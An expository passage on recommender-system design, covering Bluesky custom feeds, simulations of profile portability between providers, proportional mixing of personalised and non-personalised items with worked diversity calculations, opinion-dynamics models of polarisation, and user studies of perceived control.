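Most Bluesky feeds have very few followers. Bluesky doesn't reveal who has pinned or viewed a feed, so Zhou and colleagues counted the people who had "liked" it. They found 49,069 feeds with at least one like, with a median of three likes and a mean of 26.9. Only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Likes are an imperfect measure, since people can like a feed and never open it again, or use it daily without liking it. Still, although there are tens of thousands of feeds, in practice people mostly choose among the much smaller number they have heard of.

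Most of these feeds don't personalise anything either. Of the 24 makers, 21 used a ready-made tool such as SkyFeed, Graze or Bluesky Feed Creator, and most of their feeds collected every post that contained certain words or hashtags. Others showed only posts from approved accounts. Such a feed has no user profile and looks the same to everyone. Switching to it changes the topic, as a Personal Mode with a set focus might, but the feed doesn't learn what the user likes within that topic.

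Zhou and colleagues found that feed makers took two main approaches. Some wanted to provide useful content, such as good journalism, and typically set up their rules and left the feed to run. Others wanted to bring a community together, so they welcomed newcomers, removed spam and took part in discussions. One maker of a fandom feed had sent thousands of messages telling people about feeds and how to set up their accounts. Several makers complained that Bluesky does little to help people find feeds, and one said that new users still see the same top feeds as two years earlier.

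In 67.5% of the feeds, none of the latest posts (up to 500 per feed) came from the maker. Among feeds where the maker did post, the median feed averaged 11.94 likes, reposts and replies per post, compared with 1.56 in the other feeds. The makers' efforts may explain some of this difference. But people can also respond to these posts from elsewhere on Bluesky, and makers may be more willing to take part in feeds that are already active.

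Nearly all of this work is unpaid. Makers cover their costs themselves or ask for donations, and some run advertisements. One large news feed, in which about 2% of posts are ads, earned its maker an estimated $2,000–3,000 in a year. Roughly half of that went to other projects built on the same protocol. A developer whose tool hosts thousands of feeds said that donations from about 150 supporters no longer paid for the servers.

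The cost of running a personalised feed depends on the method. Spacecowboy runs For You on a gaming PC in a living room for about $30 a month. AT Protocol's *MySky* (2026) describes a feed whose ranking users can adjust. It says that running all of the feed's software independently costs thousands of dollars a month, because the system has to analyse every post on the network.

A feed's maker can change what it shows at any time, even after people have pinned it. MovieLens users didn't have this problem. One maker turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another maker worried that someone could buy a popular feed and use it to push an agenda without its users knowing. Most feeds don't publish their rules, so users have to notice such changes from the posts themselves.

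Users also have to trust more people with their data. The For You feed logs the posts it has shown each person and how that person responded. A tool developer told Zhou and colleagues that they would prefer Bluesky not to collect such data at all, partly because they feared someone would use it for personalised advertising. But feed makers need some of this data to compete with Discover, Bluesky's own personalised feed. One maker said that only the newly released interaction data made "real recommendation work" possible.

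### How many people leave the default feed

Bluesky's public data doesn't include which feed people are looking at, so nobody can tell from it how many users have left Discover. Some feed makers publish their own visitor numbers, which give a rough idea.

According to Spacecowboy, about 72,000 people a day loaded For You in April 2026, equal to about 7% of the roughly 1 million accounts that liked something on Bluesky each day. MySky had over 60,000 daily users in September 2026. *Bluesky in numbers* (bskycheck, 2026) counted 1,102,317 active accounts on 24 October, so MySky's share was around 5%.

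These shares can't be added together, because one person may use both feeds as well as Discover. They may also be too high. Greenwood and Garg point out that Bluesky sometimes loads a feed in advance, even if the user never looks at it, and people who only read may be missing from the totals. But the figures also leave out everyone who has switched to a chronological feed. Users can make Following their main feed and remove Discover, as Suder (2024) explains in *A complete guide to Bluesky*.

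For You and MySky are both personalised, and Zhou and colleagues report that For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky as they were finishing their study. As on MovieLens, many people who choose a different algorithm seem to want better personalisation, or at least personalisation by someone else.

### Coming back to a feed

Greenwood and Garg's own feed, Paper Skygest, shows posts about research papers from accounts the user follows, newest first. Between March and September 2025, an average of 1,029 people used it each day.

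About half of the users in the analysis more or less stopped using the feed after the first week. The others continued, and 16 weeks later they were using it only slightly less than in their second week. In an average week, 810 people opened the feed on at least five days. This is very different from MovieLens, where people made a choice and kept it. Bluesky users can keep a research feed next to their other feeds and open it when they want to read about research.

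Usage was also higher on weekdays than at weekends, as one would expect if people used the feed for work and something else in their free time. But Greenwood and Garg don't compare this with the weekly pattern for Bluesky as a whole, and academics may use social media more when they are at their desks.

To see whether the feed changed what people engaged with, the researchers compared the likes of 796 people in the week before and the week after each person first used it. All of them were already liking both research posts and other posts. In the second week, they liked 0.56 more research posts on average, and the share of their likes that went to research rose by 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.0). There was no comparison group, so some of the increase may have happened anyway. People are more likely to try a feed of papers when they have just become more interested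 in research or when their field has a big conference that week.

The order of the posts also seemed to matter. People were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first in the feed as one that never got higher than fifth. Since the feed is chronological, this wasn't because an algorithm had put the most appealing posts at the top, though some people may have opened the feed just after a friend posted in order to like that post. Switching to a feed with the same posts in a different order could therefore change what people respond to.

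### Taking a profile to another provider

When a user switches to a feed from a different provider, someone has to decide what happens to the user's profile. McKinnie and Canel (2025), in *Fairness for niche users and providers*, distinguish four possible regimes, depending on whether the new provider gets the profile and whether the old provider has to delete it.

| | The old provider keeps the profile | The old provider deletes it |
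|---|---|---|
| **The new provider doesn't get it** | Algorithm-specific | Cold start |
| **The new provider gets it** | Universal | User ownership |

Suppose someone makes 100 clicks with provider A, moves to provider B and makes 20 more. The regimes leave the two providers with different amounts of data:

| Regime | Clicks A can use | Clicks B can use | Clicks A can use if the person returns |
|---|---|---|---|
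| Algorithm-specific | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Cold start | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| User ownership | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Universal | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Bluesky mixes two of these regimes. Public likes work roughly as in the universal regime, because every feed maker can read them. Private records of what someone does in a particular feed are closer to the algorithm-specific regime.

A provider that knows nothing about its users can't personalise much, so people might do better when they can take their data with them. McKinnie and Canel tested this in a simulation based on the ratings of 6,040 MovieLens users. As a niche genre they chose horror, the favourite of 1.47% of users (about 89 people). One simulated provider recommended all kinds of films and the other specialised in horror. Everyone started with the general provider.

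Each day, a user received ten recommendations and picked one or none. The simulation measured how well the list matched the user's preferred genres and updated a running average:

new average = (2 × old average + today's match) / 3

At the end of each ten-day cycle, a user whose average was below 0.2 considered switching. They switched if they hadn't tried the other provider yet or if it had served them better. For example, if a user with an average of 0.26 gets a list that scores 0.05, their average drops to (0.52 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.19, which is low enough for them to consider switching.

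The table shows how well recommendations matched users' tastes in the last of ten cycles, and how many clicks film studios received over all ten. Horror studios are studios that mainly make horror films.

| | Match for horror fans | Match for other users | Clicks for horror studios | Clicks for other studios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | 0.246 | 0.413 | 68 | 13,712 |
| Algorithm-specific | 0.525 | 0.421 | 286 | 12,719 |
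| Cold start | 0.508 | 0.423 | 298 | 15,320 |
| User ownership | 0.501 | 0.417 | 550 | 14,193 |
| Universal | 0.511 | 0.422 | 660 | 14,994 |

Being able to switch feeds roughly doubled how well recommendations matched horror fans' tastes, and whether their profiles moved with them made almost no difference to that match. Other users were barely affected. Horror studios got about twice as many clicks when profiles moved with users as when they didn't. These numbers come from a single set of runs, so small differences between the regimes may be due to chance.

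### A larger simulation

Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, repeated the exercise with more data. They used films, books and video games, with romance, paranormal fantasy and platform games as the niches. They tested three recommendation algorithms on each under four regimes, ran every combination five times, and compared each of the 36 combinations with a baseline in which nobody could switch.

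Niche users did better in 35 of the 36 cases, partly because of how the simulation was designed. The specialist provider recommended only items from the niche genre, and the researchers judged recommendations by how well they matched a user's favourite genres, so fans of the niche were very likely to score higher there. Mainstream users did slightly worse in most cases, with changes ranging from −26.4% to +3.9%.

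This time, what happened to the profiles sometimes mattered a great deal to niche users. The difference was largest for video games, with an algorithm called ItemKNN that recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen:

| Regime | Platform-game fans | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-specific | +192.2% | −3.4% |
| Cold start | +192.2% | −17.5% |
| User ownership | +28.2% | −26.4% |
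| Universal | +22.2% | −12.5% |

Fans of platform games did much better when profiles didn't move. Buhayh and colleagues think this is because of the other people who tried the specialist provider. Under user ownership and the universal regime, curious mainstream users brought their whole histories, so the specialist learned from data that mostly had nothing to do with platform games. When profiles stayed behind, it learned only from what people had clicked on its own service, where every item belonged to the niche.

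The pattern was weaker for books, where the regimes differed by only a few percentage points. Nearly a third of the books were paranormal fantasy, and niche and mainstream readers had fairly similar tastes, so mainstream histories did less harm. With one of the algorithms, romance fans did slightly better under user ownership (+7.5%) than under the algorithm-specific regime (+2.8%). Sharing data can therefore help or hurt, depending on how relevant that data is to what the new provider recommends.

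The results for creators were inconsistent. Under the universal regime, film studios that specialised in romance received 356.9% more clicks with ItemKNN but 63.2% fewer with another algorithm. There were only 18 such studios, so a few popular films could strongly affect the average. Creators of niche books lost clicks in 10 of 12 cases, so the earlier finding that niche creators benefit when profiles move with users doesn't seem to hold in general. Mainstream creators lost clicks in 34 of 36 cases.

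### Several profiles on one platform

The regimes have rough equivalents on a single platform. Saved settings that share one history resemble the universal regime, and Buhayh and colleagues make the same comparison for platforms that run more than one algorithm. Separate histories within an account resemble the algorithm-specific regime, and a private browsing session resembles a cold start.

Irrelevant history can probably make recommendations worse here too, as it did in the cooking and politics example, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over from the simulations. There, the specialist performed worse because it learned from *other people's* irrelevant clicks. A single platform can learn from all its users' clicks, whichever profile they belong to, so giving one person a separate cooking profile would barely change the data behind the whole system.

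The simulated users also differ from the people who would want several profiles. In both simulations, each user has one fixed set of tastes, so nobody wants horror on Saturday night and the news on Monday morning. In the 2025 simulation, horror fans who moved to the specialist never went back, like the MovieLens users who found an algorithm they liked and kept it.

Finally, simulated users always notice when their recommendations are poor, and switching takes them no effort. Real people often leave a control alone, as three-quarters of MovieLens users did. If only a quarter of the horror fans had switched, and had gained as much as in the simulation, the average match for horror fans would have risen from 0.25 to about 0.31 instead of 0.51. The true figure might be higher, since people with poor recommendations have more reason to switch. On MovieLens, users who started with the non-personalised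 Peasant were the most likely to switch.

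## Choosing how much of the feed is personalised

A MovieLens user who switched from the Wizard to the Peasant gave up personalised predictions for every film on the site. With a proportional opt-out, the same user could keep the Wizard for seven films in ten and get the other three from a non-personalised list. The user sets the personalised share, s, and the system mixes the two lists to match it. Other design choices remain, including where on the page the non-personalised items go, what they are, and whether clicking on them changes the profile.

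### Mixing two lists

A basic version of the method has six steps:

1. The system builds a personalised list by scoring candidates with the user profile and sorting them, as in an ordinary feed.
2. It builds a second list by a rule that ignores the profile, such as drawing items at random or sorting them by views. Both lists go through the same filters for spam and old posts.
3. It reads the user's setting for s.
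4. It decides which list fills each slot. It can use a quota, which gives the personalised list s × n of the n slots, or leave each slot to chance, with probability s of a personalised item.
5. It removes duplicates.
6. It puts the chosen items in order.

With ten slots and s = 0.7, a quota always produces seven personalised items and three others. Filling each slot at random, with a 70% chance of a personalised item, produces the same average, but only about 27% of screens have exactly seven. About 15% have five or fewer, and about one in 35 has only personalised items. A user who has just moved the slider and gets that last kind of screen will probably conclude that the slider doesn't work. Across a thousand items, though, the share rarely strays more than three percentage points from 70%. Quotas have a smaller problem with rounding. At s = 0.75, the quota is seven and a half items, so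 the system has to alternate between seven and eight.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users, has mixed random videos into live feeds, although its users had no say in it. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, which ran for just over two weeks. Each time the system recommended a list of videos, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one of them, chosen at random, with a video from a pool of 7,583. The company did not disclose the probability, but random videos were clearly rare, since the dataset contains 1.2 million of them and 322 million ordinary recommendations from the month that included the experiment. For these feeds, s was probably about 0.99.

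Duplicates matter most when the second list consists of popular items, since the personalised list is likely to contain some of them already. Suppose two of the three most popular videos are also among the user's seven personalised ones. If the system deletes the copies and fills the gaps from the personalised list, the user gets nine personalised videos and one popular one, so s is really 0.9. If it fills the gaps with the fourth and fifth most popular videos instead, the user still gets seven personalised videos and three popular ones.

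### Why three items in ten may get a tenth of the attention

The order of the items matters because people look at the top of a feed more than the bottom. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, measure the exposure of a group of items by adding up the visibility of the slots they occupy:

exposure = sum of π(k) over every slot k that holds an item from the group

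Here π(k) is the visibility of slot k, for example the probability that the user sees it. Suppose it is 1 for the first slot and falls by a fifth with each further slot, to 0.8, 0.64 and so on. The visibilities of the ten slots add up to 4.46. If the system lists the seven personalised items first, the three non-personalised items occupy the last three slots, whose visibilities add up to 0.51. The user asked for 30% non-personalised content, but that content gets only 11% of the total visibility, and a user who stops after seven items sees none of it.

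A designer could accidentally push most of the non-personalised items to the bottom of the feed by sorting the finished mix by predicted engagement, because the system didn't pick those items for their predicted engagement.

Shuffling the ten items would give the three a 30% share of visibility on average, though any one screen could be lopsided. *Rank-sensitive proportional aggregations in dynamic recommendation scenarios* (Balcar, Škrhák and Peška, 2022) uses a more regular method, adapted from the D'Hondt rule that many countries use to turn votes into seats in parliament. In the simplest version, each list starts with votes in proportion to its share, here 7 and 3. For every slot, the system divides each list's votes by one more than the number of items that list has already placed, and gives the slot to the list with the higher result.

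| Slot | Personalised list | Non-personalised list | Slot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 3.00 | Personalised |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.00 | Personalised |
| 3 | 2.33 | 3.00 | Non-personalised |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.50 | Personalised |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.50 | Personalised |
| 6 | 1.40 | 1.50 | Non-personalised |
| 7 | 1.40 | 1.00 | Personalised |
| 8 | 1.17 | 1.00 | Personalised |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Personalised (tie) |
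| 10 | 0.88 | 1.00 | Non-personalised |

Wherever the user stops reading, neither list is short of its share by a whole item or more. Unlike a candidate in most elections, who belongs to one party, an item can be on more than one list, so Balcar and colleagues' version lets it count partly towards each.

With the same visibility figures as before, the three non-personalised items now get 25% of the total visibility, which is below 30% because D'Hondt slightly favours the larger list, as it does large parties in elections. The Sainte-Laguë rule, another voting method, divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on instead of 1, 2, 3. It would put the three items in slots 2, 6 and 9 and raise their share to 29%.

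Likes on Paper Skygest suggest that real attention may fall off faster than in this example. In apps that show one video at a time, users see every item until they stop, so the order matters less. But they can swipe away an unwanted video after a second, so 30% of the videos may make up a much smaller share of viewing time.

### How varied the mix is

The effect of s on exposure diversity follows from the Gini-Simpson index, D, which is one minus the sum of the squared topic shares. Call the topic shares of the personalised list a₁, a₂ and so on, and those of the non-personalised list b₁, b₂ and so on. In the mix, topic i has the share s aᵢ + (1 − s) bᵢ. Its square is

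s² aᵢ² + (1 − s)² bᵢ² + 2s(1 − s) aᵢbᵢ

Since 2aᵢbᵢ equals aᵢ² + bᵢ² − (aᵢ − bᵢ)², this simplifies to

s aᵢ² + (1 − s) bᵢ² − s(1 − s)(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Adding this up over all topics and subtracting the total from one gives

D = s D(a) + (1 − s) D(b) + s(1 − s) × Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

The first two terms add up to the average diversity of the two lists, weighted by their shares. The last term is the extra diversity that comes from combining lists with different topics. If a platform's popular videos cover the same topics in the same proportions as someone's personalised feed, the last term is zero and mixing them in doesn't change D.

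Take the cooking-heavy feed from earlier, with a = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) and D(a) = 0.34, and suppose the non-personalised list covers all five topics evenly, so that D(b) = 0.80. The squared differences add up to 0.46. At s = 0.7,

D = 0.7 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.57

So giving up 30% of the personalised items takes this feed about halfway from its original diversity to the maximum.

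The mix of items a user opens differs from the mix the feed shows. If people click on 30% of personalised items and 5% of non-personalised ones, whatever the topic, then out of 100 items at s = 0.7, the user opens an average of 21 of the 70 personalised items and 1.5 of the other 30. Personalised items therefore get 93% of the clicks. Replacing s with 0.93 in the formula gives a consumption diversity of about 0.40. The table repeats the calculation for other settings. All these figures are illustrative because they depend on the assumed topic shares and click rates.

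| Personalised share of items (s) | Exposure diversity | Personalised share of clicks | Consumption diversity | Clicks per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.34 | 100% | 0.34 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 98% | 0.36 | 27.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.40 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 86% | 0.46 | 17.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 72% | 0.56 | 12.5 |
| 0.0 | 0.80 | 0% | 0.80 | 5 |

The first few non-personalised items add more to exposure diversity than later ones do, but hardly anything to consumption diversity. This user would have to lower s to about 0.3 to make their clicks as varied as the feed is at s = 0.7. They would then find less than half as much to click on as in a fully personalised feed.

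Data from Kuaishou suggest that the real gap in engagement is large, though perhaps less than sixfold. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12,472 users responded to the same 5,486 videos in ordinary recommendations and in random insertions. On average, people watched 33.6% of a video when it was recommended and 13.3% when it was inserted at random, a ratio of about 2.5. If all videos were equally long, personalised ones would then get 85% of the viewing at s = 0.7, and the diversity of what people watched would be 0.46.

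When Zhang and colleagues compared views of the same video, about 73% of the gap remained, averaged over categories. The rest arose because the recommender showed some videos more often than others. Personalisation may not explain all of the 73%, since the two sets of views could also differ in time, context and position in the feed. The random videos also appealed more in some categories than in others. Someone who loves cooking will probably open random recipes more often than random travel videos, in which case their clicks would be less varied than the example suggests.

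The formula also covers a person who divides their time between two profiles, where s is the share of items they see under the first profile, and a and b are the topic shares of the two. Suppose a cooking profile has the shares (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) and a politics profile has (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Each has a diversity of 0.34. If the person sees half their items under each, the squared differences add up to 1.30, and diversity over the whole week is 0.34 + 0.25 × 1.30 = 0.67, about twice the diversity of a sitting with either profile. A single profile that mixed the same items would also score 0.67 for the week, so separate profiles don't necessarily increase variety and may only divide it between sittings.

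### What can fill the rest

The setting s determines how many items come from the second list, and the designer determines what is on it.

| Source of the other items | What the system uses to choose them | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Only the pool of available items | Many items interest few people |
| Popular items | Other users' behaviour | Overlap with the personalised list |
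| Followed accounts | The list of accounts the user follows | Often like-minded |
| Editors' picks | People's judgement | Cost, and the editors' own leanings |
| Items chosen to differ | Usually the user profile or current feed | Not an opt-out from personalisation |

A random draw reflects the mix of videos in its pool, so if 60% of a platform's videos are about gaming, about 60% of the random ones will be too. To produce the even spread in the worked example, the draw must first pick a topic and then a video within it. The pool also needs some quality control, and Kuaishou removed advertisements and other spam before drawing from it.

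A feed can mix personalised items with popular ones, which have already appealed to other users. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) describes an earlier simulation in which users received such a mix. Over time, users consumed more relevant items and good items rose to the top, which did not happen when users chose by popularity alone. But recommending popular items also makes them more popular. Giving every user a feed with 30% popular items could therefore make each feed more varied while making different users' feeds more alike.

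Posts from followed accounts are far from a neutral sample, even though they don't depend on inferred interests. Vendeville, Giovanidis and colleagues (2022), in *Opening up echo chambers via optimal content recommendation*, studied 8,277 Twitter accounts that discussed the 2017 French presidential election. They worked out what each user would see in an unranked feed of posts from followed accounts. On average, 73% of those posts came from supporters of the user's own party, and for about 30% of users the figure was over 90%. All the users studied had posted about the election and had a party that experts could identify, so they were probably more partisan than most. For users like them, replacing personalised items with posts from followed accounts might add little political variety.

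Editors' picks require no data about the user, and editors can include a story because it is important, whether or not many people click on it. On many news sites, editors already choose the most prominent stories while software personalises other parts of the page. An editor who picks 30 stories a day could fill 30% of everyone's 100-item feed with the same stories. The method is less practical for someone who scrolls through a thousand videos.

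A system can also look for items that differ from what the user usually gets. *Looks Can Be Deceiving* (2023) scores films on novelty and diversity. A film's novelty is one minus the share of users who have given feedback on it, so a film rated by 900 out of 1,000 users scores 0.1, and one rated by 20 scores 0.98. Its diversity is its average distance from the films already on the list, based on how users have rated them. Some of the paper's algorithms weigh relevance, novelty and diversity differently for each user. Unlike s, this kind of control makes every item a little less predictable while keeping all of them personalised.

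De Pasquale and colleagues suggest setting a minimum exposure for each topic or viewpoint and then choosing the most relevant items that satisfy it. If the minimum requires a political post, someone who loves cooking might get one about food prices, which is more likely to interest them than a random political post. A more diverse list can also get nearly as many clicks as a standard one. In *Beyond Centralization*, for example, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) found that a film list with 60% genre-diverse items had a click rate of 62.07%, against 65.37% for a standard list.

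Vendeville and colleagues calculated what would happen if Twitter inserted posts chosen to make feeds as politically diverse as possible. With 2% of such posts, the average share from a user's own party was 50%, down from the observed 73%. Most of that drop seems to come from the model, which gave a share of 55% even without inserted posts because its simulated users shared posts without regard to party. The effect of the inserted posts is therefore better measured by comparing 55% with 50%.

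Even that smaller effect depends on people sharing the inserted posts with their followers. If nobody does, replacing 2% of the feed can reduce a 73% share to no lower than 71.5%. A slider that only one person uses would have roughly this direct effect, because nearly all the people they follow would still share the same posts as before.

### Adventure Balance and Disruption

Wu and colleagues' Adventure Balance slider fills the non-personalised share of the feed with random items. Moving it from right to left takes the feed from fully personalised to something like what a visitor without an account would see. A scheduling option, Adventure Time, lets users ask for, for example, 30% adventurous content from 10 to 11 p.m. at weekends.

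With a schedule, the overall share depends on when the person uses the app. If someone scrolls at a steady pace for ten hours a week, two of them during those weekend slots, random items make up 6% of their feed for the week. The slider is at 0.7 during those two hours, but s is 0.94 for the whole week. That may suit a person who wants a break from their usual feed on Saturday night, but it probably won't satisfy someone who wants to see a wider range of news.

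Users can also schedule Disruption, the setting for posts that go against their usual interests or beliefs, and limit it to certain subjects, such as politics, culture from unfamiliar regions or other industries. Because the system uses the user profile to choose these posts, they count as personalised items, and s stays at 1 even if the user asks only for disruption. Disruption may be a good way to encounter opposing views, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the platform to stop using their data.

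The two settings can also conflict. Suppose the slider is at 0.7 and Disruption is at one post in ten. If the disruptive post takes a personalised slot, the user gets six familiar posts, one disruptive post and three random ones. If it takes a random slot, they get seven familiar posts, one disruptive post and two random ones, which raises s to 0.8 because the disruptive post also counts as personalised. The first option keeps s at 0.7, and a working design would need a rule to ensure it.

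Users can turn on labels for both kinds of post. Clicking a label brings up a short explanation and a link to the settings. Users could also count the labelled posts to check whether the system is following their instructions.

### When clicks on other items train the profile

People will click on some of the second list, whatever it contains, and the designer has to decide whether those clicks count towards the profile. In the cooking example, the profile had 32 points for cooking and 2 for each of the other four topics. Suppose the user sets s to 0.7 and opens one travel video from the non-personalised part. If the click adds the usual 5 points, travel rises from 2 of 40 points (5%) to 7 of 45 (16%), which is enough for one of the seven personalised slots.

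The slider has then changed the personalised part of the feed as well as the mix. If the user moves it back to 1 a month later, they won't get their old feed back. Someone who was tired of cooking videos may be glad of that. But someone who opened one strange video out of curiosity may be shown more like it, as happens after a one-off search.

If the clicks don't count, the opposite problem arises, because the profile learns only from items it helped to select, and each click on cooking among those items still strengthens cooking in the profile. If the personalised list eventually contains only cooking, while s stays at 0.7 and the other items are still spread evenly over five topics, exposure diversity falls from 0.57 to 0.41. The feed becomes much narrower even though the user hasn't moved the slider.

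Counting these clicks is also useful to platforms because ordinary logs contain little information about what people would think of items the system never shows them. Kuaishou inserted random videos for this reason. Zhang and colleagues used about nine days of these insertions to estimate how far ordinary recommendations overstated the appeal of each category. When they applied these corrections to the following eight days, the average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

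Wu and colleagues left feedback buttons off adventurous and disruptive posts because they worried that feedback would reinforce the user's existing preferences and make these posts less surprising. Users then can't like such a post, but many systems also learn from viewing time. An earlier audit cited by Davidson and Ye found that watching at least a quarter of a TikTok video significantly affected later recommendations. To keep the two parts separate, a system would have to ignore viewing time for these posts too. It could still offer a button such as "Add this to my interests", so that the profile changes only when the user wants it to.

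The same choice arises at s = 0, where the user sees no personalised items. If the system keeps recording clicks, the profile continues to grow and can be used whenever the user turns personalisation back on.

### Models of the whole loop

The loop is longer if the feed also changes what people think. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with a very simple model, in which each user has an opinion x between 0 and 1. After each item, the opinion moves a small step, c, towards the item's stance, r:

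new x = (1 − c)x + c r

A fully personalised system shows items with r = 1 to everyone above 0.5 and items with r = 0 to everyone else. One group of users starts between 0.5 and 0.7 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. Over time, personalisation pushes the first group towards 1 and the second towards 0.

Now suppose a share 1 − s of the items have random stances, which average 0.5. The items shown to the upper group then have an average stance of s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.5. At s = 0.7 this is 0.85, so opinions in that group hover around 0.85 instead of approaching 1. Opinions in the lower group likewise end up around 0.15, provided that nobody crosses the middle. The gap between the groups is 0.7, which is smaller than the gap of 1 under full personalisation but much larger than the initial gap of 0.2 between their averages. In this model, a 30% share of random items limits polarisation but does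 not prevent it.

De Pasquale and colleagues also simulated 100 such users with different shares of random content. More random content reduced both polarisation and engagement. Engagement fell because the simulation assumes that people engage more with items they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with things that make them angry.

Davidson and Ye built a more detailed model with 500 users and a single topic, on which opinions range from −1 to 1. In each of 1,000 rounds, the system shows every user one item. The model assumes the following:

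- Users tend to like items close to their own opinion and dislike distant ones, with some randomness.
- They watch more of an item that is on their side, especially if both the item and their opinion are extreme. They watch about half of any neutral item.
- Watching an item pulls their opinion towards it, although their starting opinion always keeps a weight of 10%.
- Users influence one another only through the items that become popular.

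The system gives each item a score. In the main version, half of the score reflects how the user has responded to such items before, and half reflects the item's share of everyone's recent likes. The parameter α sets how strongly the system favours high scores. If one item scores 0.3 more than another, the system is 1.8 times as likely to pick it at α = 2, about 8 times at α = 7 and about 400 times at α = 20. Raising α therefore turns a nearly random feed into one dominated by items that have already done well.

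This differs from a proportional opt-out, because no fixed share of the feed is untailored and users don't control α. The setting α = 7 comes closest to a mostly personalised feed with occasional surprises. Users like more than 80% of what they see, and the system sometimes shows them something it hasn't tailored to them.

With 21 possible stances, populations that started out mostly neutral became more polarised as α rose. The increase was steep above α = 16, where a measure of extreme opinions rose by 69% and a measure of the spread of opinions rose by 34%. Populations that had already split into two camps became less polarised as α rose. So in this model, more personalisation doesn't always mean more polarisation.

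Davidson and Ye then kept α at 7 and varied the number of stances on offer. When there were only two, both extreme, opinions moved to the extremes. The occasional untailored item couldn't moderate them, because it was extreme too. With three to nine stances, a single item often spread to nearly everyone and drew opinions together. This was usually a neutral item, if one was available. With many more stances, users could find items close to what they already thought, and their opinions changed little.

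Popularity had a similar effect. With 11 stances and α still at 7, polarisation increased when users' own history made up more than half of the score, particularly in populations that started out neutral, and fell sharply when popularity made up more than half. But popular items reduce polarisation in the model by showing everybody the same thing, so exposure diversity collapses as opinions converge. This weakens the case for using them to fill the non-personalised part of a feed.

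The convergence on neutral items was also partly due to the starting conditions. Opinions in both populations were balanced around zero, so a neutral item was the one most people could accept. If most users had leaned to one side, the popular item would probably have leaned that way too and shifted the other users towards it. Davidson and Ye note another limitation: only one item can go viral at a time, whereas real groups have their own favourites. They also chose most of the settings, including how easily people change their minds, rather than estimating them from real users. When they made the users much harder to influence, the effects were similar in kind but much smaller.

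## Whether these controls give people more agency

The users in the simulations by De Pasquale and colleagues and by Davidson and Ye could not choose how personalised their feeds were. Other researchers have given real people that choice, or shown them what it might look like, and asked how much control they felt they had. Most of this work measures perceived control, and much less checks effective control.

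### An experiment on explanation and control

The most direct test of a proportional opt-out is an experiment with 161 people, published in 2025 in the final version of *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*. Each participant tried one version of a news recommender. The versions differed in whether they explained their use of personal data, let people control that data, and let people set how much of the news was personalised. An explanation alone did not give people a sense of agency and could make them feel less powerful. People felt more agency when they could also control the outcome.

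The researchers had published a plan for the experiment in 2024, with five versions:

| Version | Notice about data use | Choice to refuse data collection | Choice of personalised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The notice was a cookie disclaimer that listed the kinds of data the site would collect. In versions 4 and 5, people could choose how much of their news the algorithm should tailor to them, down to 0%.

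Comparing versions 1 and 2 shows the effect of the notice, and comparing versions 2 and 4 shows the added effect of letting people choose the share. But no version offers that choice without the notice, so this design can't show whether the choice would help people who know nothing about how the site uses their data.

A notice could plausibly leave people feeling less powerful if it describes something they can't change. Storms (2022) concluded from design workshops on news recommenders that clear explanations need to come with ways to control the system. But people may still want the notice. Participants in Wu and colleagues' interviews thought that knowing nothing was worse than having information they couldn't act on. One said, "even if it is scary, I'd rather not be in the dark".

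Everyone in the planned experiment would see the same 12 headlines, whatever settings they chose, which affects how to read the result. To select the headlines, the researchers used ChatGPT to write 50, arranged them in pairs, and asked 55 people which headline in each pair interested them more. They kept 12 that appealed about equally to Democrats and Republicans. Participants who refused data collection would also see a note saying that the recommendations were random. To make the personalisation believable, the researchers planned to ask participants about their political views first.

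Showing everyone the same headlines prevents differences in the news from affecting the ratings. It also means the choice of share has no effect, since someone who picks 0% gets the same page as someone who picks 100%. The final experiment had far fewer than the planned 500 people, so other details may have changed too. But if it still used identical headlines, it shows that a setting that does nothing can make people feel more agency.

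The smaller sample also limits what the experiment could detect. If the researchers kept all five versions, each group had about 32 people. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. With the 100 people per group originally planned, a comparison would have had the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

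### Nineteen people and a mock-up

Wu and colleagues also tested people's reactions to their TikTok mock-up, which included the Adventure Balance slider and Personal Modes. Before the study, 19 people rated the recommender systems they already used on a scale from 1 to 5. In a 75-minute video call, they then explored the mock-up while thinking aloud, and rated it using the same questions and scale.

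| | Systems they already used | Mock-up |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | 2.77 | 4.51 |
| Perceived transparency | 2.95 | 4.63 |

These are large increases. The reported test statistics imply that all 19 people rated the mock-up higher for transparency, and that 18 rated it higher for control while one person's rating stayed the same. Wu and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.88 for transparency and 0.87 for control, but these mostly reflect how consistent the change was. The test uses only the direction of each person's change and how its size ranks against other people's changes, so the effect sizes would have been the same if every increase had been a tenth as large.

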